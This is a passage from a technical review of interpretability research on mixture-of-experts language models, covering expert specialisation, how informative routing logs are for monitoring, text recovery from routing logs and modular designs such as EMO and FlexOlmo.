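| Web pages and their interfaces | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

A study that treats all code as one category would miss the separation between Java and web code. This separation also differs from specialisation by word. One feature is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. Counting the tokens that activate this feature would reveal the "<=" sign but not the link to binary search.

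These four experts are clear examples and may not be typical. Zhuo and colleagues published short labels for all 128 experts, and at least a dozen combine subjects with no obvious connection. One expert handles "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", another "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics", and a third "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The model that wrote the labels had a limit of nine words and instructions to drop the lighter themes if they did not all fit, so the labels may make experts look more focused than they are.

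A language model then sorted the labels into eleven groups. The computing group had 28 experts and the mathematics and reasoning group had 20, while art appeared in only one label. Another 36 experts belonged to groups that are not subjects, such as punctuation and document layout, features of language, and names or identifiers. So even within one layer, some experts are best described by topic and others by the form of the text.

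The autoencoder for this layer missed 25% of the variation in the layer's output, so the labels cannot cover that part. The study also includes only one model.

### Domains cross the borders between experts

Zhou and colleagues did without autoencoders and scored the model's own neurons. A neuron's importance for a set of texts is

importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖

where p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert on a token, a is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron writes to the layer's output. The sum runs over the tokens on which the expert ran. Suppose there are two such tokens, with router weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and activations of 6 and 20. The products are 3 and 4, the square root of the sum of their squares is 5, and if ‖w‖ is 2, the importance is 10.

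The lists compared earlier contain the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two random lists of this size would overlap by about 6%, so even different domains share more neurons than expected by chance.

Differences in which experts each domain uses do not fully explain the much larger overlap within a domain. Zhou and colleagues calculated that different domains would overlap by 29–49%, depending on the model, if every expert ranked its neurons in the same order whatever the subject. The observed overlap between domains was well below this, so different domains rely on different neurons even inside the experts they share. This fits the idea of superposed specialisation, in which one expert performs separate computations for unrelated inputs.

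Experts still specialise by topic to some extent, but the extent varies between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B shows clear signs of it. The experts that held more than their share of a domain's specialised neurons received 40% of routing decisions on text from that domain, compared with 14% on other text. The older Qwen1.5-MoE shows very little topic specialisation, with figures of 27% and 23%.

The neurons also matter for the models' abilities. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the top 10% of neurons for code, scores on two programming tests fell to 0.4% or less in all six models. Switching off a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points across nine tests. However, the researchers tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain, and did not exclude neurons that other domains also used. The experiment therefore shows that coding performance depends on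 these neurons, but not that they are used only for code.

Neurons that seem to specialise in a topic can partly be specialising in a task. For the same subject, the neurons important for multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% on average with those important for ordinary text or open questions, while two samples in the same format overlapped by 61–67%. A list of "medical neurons" based only on multiple-choice exam questions would therefore include many that help choose among given answers.

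An expert's contents can change even while its overall role looks stable. Between successive saved versions of OLMoE during pretraining, the ranking of experts by importance had a median correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for neurons. These small changes added up, so the neuron rankings at the start and end of pretraining had a correlation of only 0.34. Later training changed them much less, so descriptions written after pretraining should last longer than those written during it.

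### Which claims conflict?

Several of these findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert does when it has the largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues describe what it does whenever it runs. An expert can have one main use and many weaker ones. Similarly, a domain contains many features, so it can be spread over many experts even if most features each come mainly from one expert. For example, Java and web pages are both code, but they have different experts in Qwen3.

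The claim that one sentence is enough to describe an expert conflicts with the evidence on superposed specialisation. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that experts are not entirely monosemantic, but consider short labels adequate for whole experts. The direct comparison on OLMoE favours Lasy and colleagues, at least for predicting when an expert runs. It does not test whether short labels correctly describe an expert's largest effects, and the experiment with trigger and target words supports the claim that they do.

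Lasy and colleagues also disagree with Zhuo and colleagues about how focused a typical expert is, and here the evidence is less clear. The two teams studied different models, and Qwen3's experts may be able to specialise more narrowly because it has 128 per layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE. The Java expert shows that strongly focused experts can exist, but the theme scores cover only 4 of the 128 experts in one layer.

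Researchers also disagree about which unit to study. Herbst and colleagues treat the whole expert as an effective unit of analysis, whereas Zhou and colleagues argue that specialisation occurs at the level of neurons. The differences between domains inside a single expert support Zhou and colleagues, although a list of thousands of neurons is not a readable description either. Expert labels may be a good way to find a component that strongly affects Java code, but they are a less reliable guide to what that component does on a particular token.

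## Does knowing which experts ran tell you what the model is doing?

It is easy to record which experts a model uses. For each token, gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, and an engineer can save those 96 choices while the model runs, without training an autoencoder or writing labels. Some researchers have proposed using these routing logs to monitor models. This would work best if similar choices of experts meant similar computations and people could tell what those computations were.

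### Similar states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing is only as interpretable as the internal states behind it. A router computes its scores by multiplying a token's vector h by a matrix P, which has one row per expert. This operation cannot give very different scores to two nearly identical vectors. In simplified form,

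‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ c · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The left side is the difference between two tokens' scores, ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is the distance between their vectors, and c is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any difference. The full version, Proposition 1, measures the distance only along the main directions in which the model's vectors vary and adds a small remainder for the other directions.

Suppose a router has two experts, and their scores are the first and second numbers in a token's vector. Similar vectors always get similar scores, as (2, 1, 0) and (2.1, 1, 0) do. But (2, 1, 9) gets exactly the same scores as (2, 1, 0), because the third number has no effect on routing, so similar scores don't guarantee that the vectors are similar.

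The researchers found this pattern in all five models they tested. Tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, while tokens with different vectors sometimes had similar scores and sometimes did not. (Their abstract calls similar states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but by their own results they are only sufficient.)

They conclude that specialisation comes from how a model represents text, not from the routing architecture. This is a stronger conclusion than the inequality supports, because training adjusts the router and the representations together, so each can influence the other. The inequality also doesn't rule out readable routing. Like a router, a linear probe for French multiplies the model's vectors by fixed weights, and its output is easy to understand because someone trained it on labelled examples. A router with 128 experts resembles 128 probes trained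 without labels. Experiments are needed to find out whether their outputs match categories that people recognise.

### The part of the state that routing ignores

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split each token's vector into a part that determines the router's scores and a remainder that doesn't affect them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vector has 2,048 dimensions and the router scores 128 experts, so at least 1,920 dimensions don't affect which experts the layer selects. The selected experts still process those dimensions, so a log of which experts ran omits most of what they work on.

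Across six models, the part of a token's representation that determined routing in one layer predicted the top-scoring expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time, while the rest of the representation predicted it about 65–75% of the time. Information that has no effect on routing in one layer can therefore affect it in the next, so Ye and colleagues propose studying a token's path through several layers instead of single experts.

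One study recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. Tokens with the same top expert in all nine layers often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens on the same path unsurprisingly have more in common than tokens that share one expert. A person would also need a catalogue of thousands of paths to use this. In a separate, more informative test, the researchers grouped tokens using only the part of the vector that determines routing. Ten samples from a group contained an average of 4.3 different tokens. When the researchers used the rest of the vector instead, the average was only 1.1, so those groups mostly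 repeated a single word. Routing paths therefore seem to reflect a token's function in context as well as its identity.

### Balancing small batches scatters a topic

How much you can learn about a text's subject from a log also depends on load balancing. Falke and colleagues found that routing separated languages more cleanly when the load had to be even only over many sequences. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had already shown a similar effect in models with up to 43 billion parameters and traced it to a detail of training software.

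Engineers divide each training batch among many processors. Most open-source software computes the balancing penalty separately on each processor's share and then averages the results. A share may contain only a few sequences, often from one domain.

Suppose one processor has only code and another has only recipes. The router sends code equally to experts 1 and 2, and recipes equally to experts 3 and 4. Using the earlier formula without its strength factor α, and assuming that the router gives no weight to the other experts, the penalty is:

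- for each processor separately: 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2
- for both processors together: 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = 1

A value of 1 means perfect balance. The separate calculation penalises a sensible division of labour and pushes the router to spread code over all four experts. To avoid this, Qiu and colleagues sum the usage counts from all processors before computing the penalty, which requires exchanging only one number per expert.

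With separate balancing, experts ran about equally often on literature, code and mathematics, and none had a selection frequency above 0.15. When balancing was done over the whole batch instead, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics, and several kinds of Chinese text shared frequently used experts that hardly overlapped with those for code. The models balanced over the whole batch also predicted text better.

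The whole batch contains more tokens and more varied text than one processor's share, so the researchers tested which difference mattered. They computed the penalty on a random sample of the whole batch, the same size as one processor's share. This gave nearly the same improvement, so the variety of the text mattered, rather than the number of tokens. Timing mattered too, since switching to the whole-batch calculation a tenth of the way through training gave only about half of the improvement in prediction. The whole-batch calculation slowed training of the largest model by 5.8%, or by 2.6% when combined with a very weak separate penalty.

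Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a possible geometric explanation. They write each token's vector as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is the part that all tokens in the batch share and ξᵢ is particular to token i. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others, every token would favour those experts. Balancing therefore pushes the router to let μ add the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In a batch of nothing but code, μ includes whatever distinguishes code from other text. The router then learns to ignore the information it would need to give code its own experts.

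They did not train models to test this, but they found that gpt-oss-20b's routers suppress shared directions in deeper layers, while two models trained without a balancing penalty show no such pattern. However, those two models were also trained with a different algorithm, which could explain the difference.

### Different routes to the same answer

Even if routing reflects the broad subject of a text, it may be hard to interpret in more detail. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems, ran them through three mixture-of-experts models, and compared which experts processed each solution. Such comparisons make sense only within one mixture-of-experts model at a time, because expert 5 in one has nothing to do with expert 5 in another.

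Each solution was represented by the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of its expert use. The overlap between two solutions was the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model. Two attempts at the same problem by the same model overlapped much more.

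So the choice of author affected routing about as much as the choice of problem. But all the problems were mathematical, so the test can't show whether medicine and code use different experts. The researchers also did not compare solutions that differed in both author and problem. If those overlapped by only 40%, the problem would clearly matter even when the authors differed. It is also hard to judge whether 60% is high, because two random sets that each contained 80% of the experts would overlap by 67%, while two random halves would overlap by only 33%.

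Routing on a prompt poorly predicts routing on the answer. The researchers compared Ling-mini's routing on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as asking for an explanation in plain or mathematical language. Expert use was almost identical while the model processed the two prompts. Once it began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the prompts did not indicate which pairs would diverge. We would expect this if routing follows the text that the model is currently processing, because the paired prompts probably shared more wording than the answers did. A log that covers only the prompt can therefore omit what the model does when it answers.

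In its deep layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for a very difficult exam question and an unrelated encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. The prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially on the model's answers, so the missing experts did matter once the model started writing.

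The researchers suspect this happens because gpt-oss begins its answers in much the same way whatever the prompt, often with words such as "We need to", and its last layers prepare that opening. The effect was weaker without the special formatting that marks a conversation, and ERNIE-4.5 did not show a comparable effect. It therefore appears to depend on a particular model's training and conversation format rather than on mixtures of experts in general.

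### Does a standing committee do most of the work?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, claim that a small group of experts dominates regardless of subject. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine areas such as physics and the humanities. For each area, they ranked the experts in each layer by average router weight.

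An expert was a candidate for a layer's "standing committee" if it ranked in the top k in at least eight of the nine areas, where k is the number of experts the model selects per token. A candidate joined the committee unless another candidate did better on the combination of average rank and consistency across areas. In nine representative layers, three from each model, the committees had two to five members and received 30% to 70% of the routing weight.

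According to the paper's abstract, the committee consistently captures most of the routing weight, but in the full results it does so in only 15 of the 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's 16. In 21 layers the committee is a single expert. Some of the high shares also follow from arithmetic. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token in addition to two shared ones, so any four of the six would hold 67% of the weight if all six were weighted equally. Its four-member committees held 65.5–70.5%.

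The more important claim is that the same experts recur across subjects. The top k experts for any two areas overlapped by about 87% on average. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing at the last token of each question. The paper does not print its prompts, but MMLU prompts usually end with "Answer:". At that point the model's task is to choose a letter, whatever the subject. The committee may therefore consist of experts that help answer multiple-choice questions. Zhou and colleagues found that the format alone can strongly affect which neurons matter.

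The concentration is so strong that it is probably specific to this position rather than typical of text in general. The study measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when one receives nearly everything. The reported average is 0.896, slightly above the 0.875 that would result if OLMoE always used the same eight of its 64 experts equally. Load balancing, which is standard in training, would normally prevent such concentration across text as a whole.

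Routing can differ even when the last token is the same, though. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the experts that Qwen models used to produce the same end marker after solving ten mathematics problems. For a typical solution, fewer than 5% of the most similar routes came from a different problem. Small but consistent differences would be enough to produce this result, so the experts used for different subjects may still overlap heavily.

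Wang, Xu and colleagues partly address the concern about MMLU by repeating their analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, holding 12–66% of the weight, in the 14 layers they report. But they grouped these texts by language rather than subject, and only eight of the 32 members of the MMLU committees in those layers were also in the web-text committees. In six layers, the two committees had no members in common. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one, so a few experts may be widely useful, but the committee as a whole depends on the kind of text.

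The researchers also tested whether the committee matters by suppressing its router weights in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to 12% for layer 2, 9% for layer 10 and 3% for layer 26. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to 36–38%.

They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing other experts. Committee members have some of the largest router weights on these questions, so removing them could do a lot of damage even if other kinds of text relied on other experts. A problem with the answer format or the scoring may also explain part of the drop. With the layer 26 committee suppressed, the model answered 62% of the questions but got only about 5% of those right, whereas random guessing among four options would get 25% right.

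If a few experts do recur across subjects, the geometric account can explain why. Texts on different subjects share grammar and other structure, so their vectors are partly similar, and the router sends similar vectors to similar sets of experts.

### What a routing log can reveal

Routing logs can contain enough information to recover most of the text a model processed. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a separate transformer to reconstruct text from gpt-oss-20b's choices of experts. After training on 100 million tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. A simpler network that decoded each token separately recovered 63.1%.

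This is possible because the choice of experts can carry enough information to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to 15.1 bits. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes at most 17.6 bits, so two layers could be enough in principle, and the log covers 24. Real choices vary less than this, but Nuriyev and Kulp still estimate an upper limit of 206 bits per token across all layers. They recommend protecting routing logs as carefully as the text.

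This is a serious privacy problem, but it does not make the model much easier to understand. Someone overseeing a model usually has the text already and could reproduce the log, apart from small numerical differences, by running the model on that text again. The log therefore helps them only if it makes something easier to notice.

Knowing which experts ran can help distinguish broad kinds of task. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Avinash (2026) counted how often OLMoE used each expert on 80 prompts and trained a classifier on the counts. The classifier distinguished code, mathematics, stories and factual questions with 92.5% accuracy. The study did not compare it with a classifier trained on the words of the prompts, which might do just as well because the categories are so different.

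Routing can also show whether several attempts at a problem agree. Chen and colleagues generated 64 solutions per problem and selected one whose routing near the start of the final answer closely resembled that of other solutions. On mathematics and science questions, this method was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% for choosing the most common answer. Unlike a vote, it also works for code, where correct programs rarely match word for word. But because the method measures agreement, it tends to select a wrong solution when most attempts make the same mistake.

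A log of which experts ran also does not show that the model needed them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the experts selected in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of the same size, using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. The choice made almost no difference when the model was confident about the next token, but when it was uncertain, the best alternative often gave the correct token a much higher probability. Picking the best of 32 alternatives after the fact exaggerates their advantage, but the model clearly did not always select the most suitable experts.

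The main limitation of a log of which experts ran is that it doesn't show what they computed. Zhou and colleagues found that domains sharing an expert can use different neurons inside it, so two identical log entries can stand for different computations. Lasy and colleagues, for example, described an expert for injuries and electronic components. A log entry for that expert doesn't show whether the model is processing a bruise or a diode.

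## Can a group of experts be used, removed or replaced on its own?

A hospital that needs a model only for medical text might not need an explanation of every expert if it could load only the experts that medicine requires. This kind of independence is easier to test than readability, because engineers can delete some experts and see what the model can still do, without having to describe any expert in words.

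The usual test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a few examples from one domain, such as biology exam questions.
2. Rank the experts in each layer by their average router share on those examples.
3. Keep the highest-ranking experts and delete the others.
4. Test the reduced model on new questions from the same domain.

Using a group of experts on its own tests whether the group is enough for its domain. In a removal test, engineers delete the highest-ranking experts for a domain and check whether the model gets worse only in that domain. A group can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if two groups can each do arithmetic, either one is enough, but deleting only one changes little.

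Ordinary mixture-of-experts models perform poorly when most of their experts are removed. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained one with 128 experts per layer, 8 of which run on each token. Its exam scores fell by about 10 points when they kept 32 experts per layer, and by about 15 when they kept 16. A more elaborate method of ranking the experts helped with larger groups but did not prevent steep losses with small ones. In such a model, the tokens of a single text go to many different experts, partly because experts respond to kinds of word. Almost any task therefore needs most of the experts.

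### One pool of experts per document

EMO, which the same researchers released in May 2026, has the same architecture, but during training all the tokens in a document must draw their experts from a shared pool. Most documents stay within one subject, so this rule pushes text on one subject towards the same experts without anyone having to label the documents.

The router picks the pool itself. Let pₜ(i) be its softmax share for expert i on token t, in a document of T tokens. The pool contains the d experts with the highest average share:

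average share of expert i = (1/T) Σ pₜ(i)

Experts outside the pool get a share of zero. The router rescales the other shares so that they sum to one, and each token selects its experts from the result:

new share of expert i = pₜ(i) / (sum of pₜ(j) over the experts j in the pool)

Take a document of three tokens, four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
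| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| patient | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| coughed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. "Patient" goes to expert 1 and "coughed" to expert 2, as they would anyway. "The" would have gone to expert 3, which is outside the pool. Its shares for experts 1 and 2 rise from 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.67 and 0.33, so it goes to expert 1. In a recipe, the same word might go to a cookery expert. The rule therefore makes it harder for any expert to specialise in words like "the".

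The size of the pool matters too. In a trial with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6% on the MMLU exam with 32 experts per layer, a quarter of the total, but only 33.6% with all of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore draw a new pool size at random for each document, from 8 up to all the experts that the router can choose. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them. However, the average pool then contains more than half of the experts, so the rule barely restricts many documents.

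Load balancing over only a few documents at a time would work against the rule, so EMO balances the load over many.

### How well small groups work

The final model has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. In the table below, the scores on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are averages over subject areas, each with its own group of experts. GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic problems. All scores are percentages.

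| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 (6%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps only a quarter of its experts, and up to 3 when it keeps an eighth. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a 15-point loss would take the ordinary mixture from 42.4% to barely above chance. EMO's groups of 16 keep 14.9 of the full model's 17.8 points above chance. A single prompt containing a few worked questions was enough to choose a group.

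In smaller training runs, groups of 32 and 8 experts matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. The groups did worse on the catch-all "other" category, which Wang, Bhagia and Min left out of their averages. The researchers reasonably point out that a set of miscellaneous questions isn't a domain, and that a modular model ought to fail there. Still, a user with wide-ranging questions would need the full model.

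The absolute scores are low by the standards of 2026. A model that solves 12% of school arithmetic problems has little arithmetic ability to lose when experts are removed, and much more capable models might be harder to divide into separable groups of experts.

### What does the full model give up?

The paper describes EMO's performance with all experts as matching that of an ordinary mixture. Its own scores after a trillion tokens are slightly less favourable:

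| Test | Ordinary mixture | EMO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Five tasks with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

EMO is behind on four of the five tests. The smaller pair of models, trained on 130 billion tokens, differed in the same direction on every test, so the gap is probably not noise. It is largest where the model has to write out an answer. This is a small loss in performance in exchange for groups that work alone.

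### Subjects instead of prepositions

To see how the experts had specialized, the researchers grouped tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by how they were routed to experts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, labelled each cluster. The ordinary mixture of experts had clusters for prepositions, proper names and definite articles. EMO had clusters for health, US politics, news reporting and film reviews, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same cluster.

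Part of this contrast follows from the training rule, which makes all tokens in a document use the same pool of experts. But a router could satisfy that rule by assigning each document to an arbitrary pool, even if that separated two articles about health, so the rule alone does not explain why documents cluster by subject.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also compared expert use across 24 human-defined domains, using 20 million web documents. For each pair of domains, they computed the cosine similarity of expert use, which is 1 if both domains use the experts in the same proportions and 0 if they share no experts. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the ordinary mixture. The domains were much more distinct in EMO, especially in later layers, with similarities below 0.4. Early layers showed little division by domain in either model.

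### Putting a retrained group back

Parnas wanted modules that programmers could replace without changing the rest of the program. In the closest test of this on EMO, a group of 32 experts per layer was trained further by itself, then put back into the full model in place of the original versions. The full model improved, but the retrained group did better on its own.

A likely reason is that the router in the full model can again send tokens to the 96 experts that took no part in the retraining. The paper calls this test preliminary and gives no scores for it. It also does not report whether the model got worse at anything else, which matters more for judging whether the experts are independent.

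No independent replication of EMO seems to have appeared since May. In the original paper, the researchers also took the ordinary mixture after its trillion tokens of training and applied the pool rule for another 50 billion. On MMLU, this model lost 3.5 points with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16. These losses are larger than EMO's but far smaller than the ordinary mixture's, so developers might be able to make existing models much more modular with about 5% more training.

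In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary mixtures that process images and text and were trained without a special rule. They used the router's weights to find the experts related to medicine, mathematics or satellite images. Retraining these while freezing the other experts worked at least as well as retraining the whole model, although it changed only 22–47% of the parameters. This is evidence that engineers can update a group separately, but it doesn't show that the group works alone, because the frozen experts still ran.

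### Removing a group is a different matter

EMO's tests with small groups do not show that deleting the health experts would make the model bad only at health. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested removal on Command A+, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. They fixed six groups of 16 experts in advance and switched off one group at a time. A group counted as a module only if removing it did more damage in its own domain than removing 16 random experts, and at most a third as much damage elsewhere.

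The table gives the rise in prediction error, measured in nats. A rise of 0.69 makes the correct text half as likely per token.

| Group | Own domain | Limit for random experts | Worst effect elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
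| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not applicable |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics all pass on these figures, but only Arabic still passes after accounting for statistical uncertainty. Arabic has its own script, which makes it easy for a router to separate. The result for mathematics also depends on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues counted correct answers instead, removing the mathematics experts lowered the mathematics score by 16 points and a general exam score by 11, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

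The study may understate how modular the model is. It seems to define each group by 16 expert numbers and to switch off the experts with those numbers in every layer, but expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next. A group chosen separately for each layer might have passed the test more easily. The test also compared languages only with other languages, so the Arabic result doesn't show what happens to code or mathematics.

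In ordinary models, whole experts may be the wrong unit to remove. Zhou and colleagues deleted individual neurons across all experts, keeping those most important to a range of domains. With 75% of the neurons left, six models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average. On GLM-4.7-Flash, one version of the method scored 2.9 points higher than a method that deletes whole experts.

### Giving each domain its own expert

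A more direct way to get separable parts is to decide on the domains first. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) did this so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Everyone starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner copies its feed-forward networks and trains the copy on private data alongside the original, keeping the original and the attention layers frozen. The copy becomes a new expert, and the owner also trains the one row of the router that scores it. To merge the results, engineers place the experts side by side and stack their router rows. To withdraw a dataset, they delete its expert and its row.

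The owners never coordinate with each other, but they all train their experts against the same frozen public model, which works like a fixed interface in software. In a version with four experts, leaving out this kind of training lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8 and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3.

After some tuning of the router on public text, the four-expert version averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, and 51.5 with the same amount of data and about twice the computation. So keeping the data apart lowers the score by a few points if the ordinary mixture can use the extra computation. FlexOlmo also takes a lot of computation to run, since the full version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters on every token.

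In return, FlexOlmo, unlike EMO, guarantees that deleting an expert removes the influence of its private data, because nothing else in the model learned from that data. The optional router tuning weakens this guarantee slightly, because it uses public text chosen to resemble the private data. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed its performance on other tasks.

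However, deleting data can leave much of the related ability intact. The public model trained without the news collection and still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. A model trained further on mathematics alone scored 15.8 on coding tests, compared with 17.2 for the full model. Deleting the code expert might therefore not stop the model from programming.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) also trained experts separately, but then trained the combined model on all the data. They made three copies of Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and trained one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. In each layer of the combined model, they used the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original as four experts, and averaged the four models' attention weights. After the joint training, the combined model scored 47.9 on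 average, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2 and 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data.

The joint stage requires all the data in one place, and after it, an expert's training data was a poor guide to its role in the merged model. Without load balancing, the model relied heavily on the mathematics expert and almost never used the code expert. With load balancing, it used the code expert more than any other for both code and mathematics.

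*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends separate training to the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Freezing the shared parts, as FlexOlmo does, made the experts considerably worse at these stages. The new recipe instead trains some shared layers in each copy of the model, such as attention during reinforcement learning, and averages those layers when merging the copies. This loses little or no performance, but the averaged layers are influenced by every dataset, so deleting one expert no longer removes all traces of its data.

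All these designs need someone to sort the training data into domains. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that such labels are expensive and often ambiguous, and that it is unclear which experts to use for a new kind of task.

### ModuleFormer and the trouble with adding experts

In *ModuleFormer*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tried to get modules without labels, three years before EMO. Their training objective rewards the model for using all its experts across a batch but only a few for any one token. With two experts and two tokens, the reward is 1 bit, the maximum, if each token goes entirely to a different expert, and 0 if each token is split evenly between the two experts.

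This objective treats each token separately. A router could maximize it by assigning every kind of word to its own expert, and nothing encourages the tokens of one document to share experts. That may be why the approach worked less well than EMO's. After training the model further on Python code, Shen and colleagues could delete 40–50% of its parameters without hurting its programming. They compared this with deleting whole layers, not with deleting experts from an ordinary mixture of experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than an ordinary mixture and got much worse with less than 40% of its experts.

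ModuleFormer also provides the clearest evidence on adding experts. Shen and colleagues froze the existing experts, added new ones and trained them on Vietnamese text alone. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 58.4% to 68.0% in Vietnamese, but fell from 80.9% to 74.5% in English. Freezing the old experts did not fully preserve accuracy in English, because the router could send English tokens to the new experts. A penalty that discouraged use of the new experts reduced the English loss to 2.2 points, but it also cut the Vietnamese gain from 9.6 points to 4.6.

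### A group that works can still be unreadable

Even a group of experts that passed every test of use, removal and replacement could be as hard to understand as a small dense model. FlexOlmo's experts are full-sized copies of a dense model's feed-forward networks, and nothing in their training discourages features from sharing neurons. People still don't know what such an expert learned, although it is useful to know which data trained it.

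EMO's groups have names such as "health", but each contains many experts, and any eight of them may run together. A group's name might help someone guess which texts will use it, but not predict which dose of a drug the model will recommend, or why.

The experts in a group may also serve other domains, as Zhou and colleagues found in ordinary mixture-of-experts models. EMO's experts may be more specialised, but Wang, Bhagia and Min did not test whether descriptions of single experts predict their behaviour. They published both EMO and its ordinary counterpart, so other researchers could use RouterInterp to test which model's experts are easier to describe.

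## What happens when experts are designed to be readable?

EMO's training rule targets groups of experts. Other researchers have redesigned the mixture-of-experts layer to make individual experts or neurons easier to describe. Several of them start from the idea that experts handle unrelated things because a layer has too few of them, and that with enough experts, each could specialize in one thing.

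The obstacle is size, because if each expert is a matrix that turns I numbers into O numbers, N experts need N × I × O parameters. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, avoid storing the matrices separately. In one version of their design, every expert is a different blend of the same R simple patterns, which takes only R × (N + I + O) parameters. For a small GPT-2 model with 256 experts per layer, this reduces the feed-forward parameters from 14.5 billion to 57 million, about as many as the dense model has.

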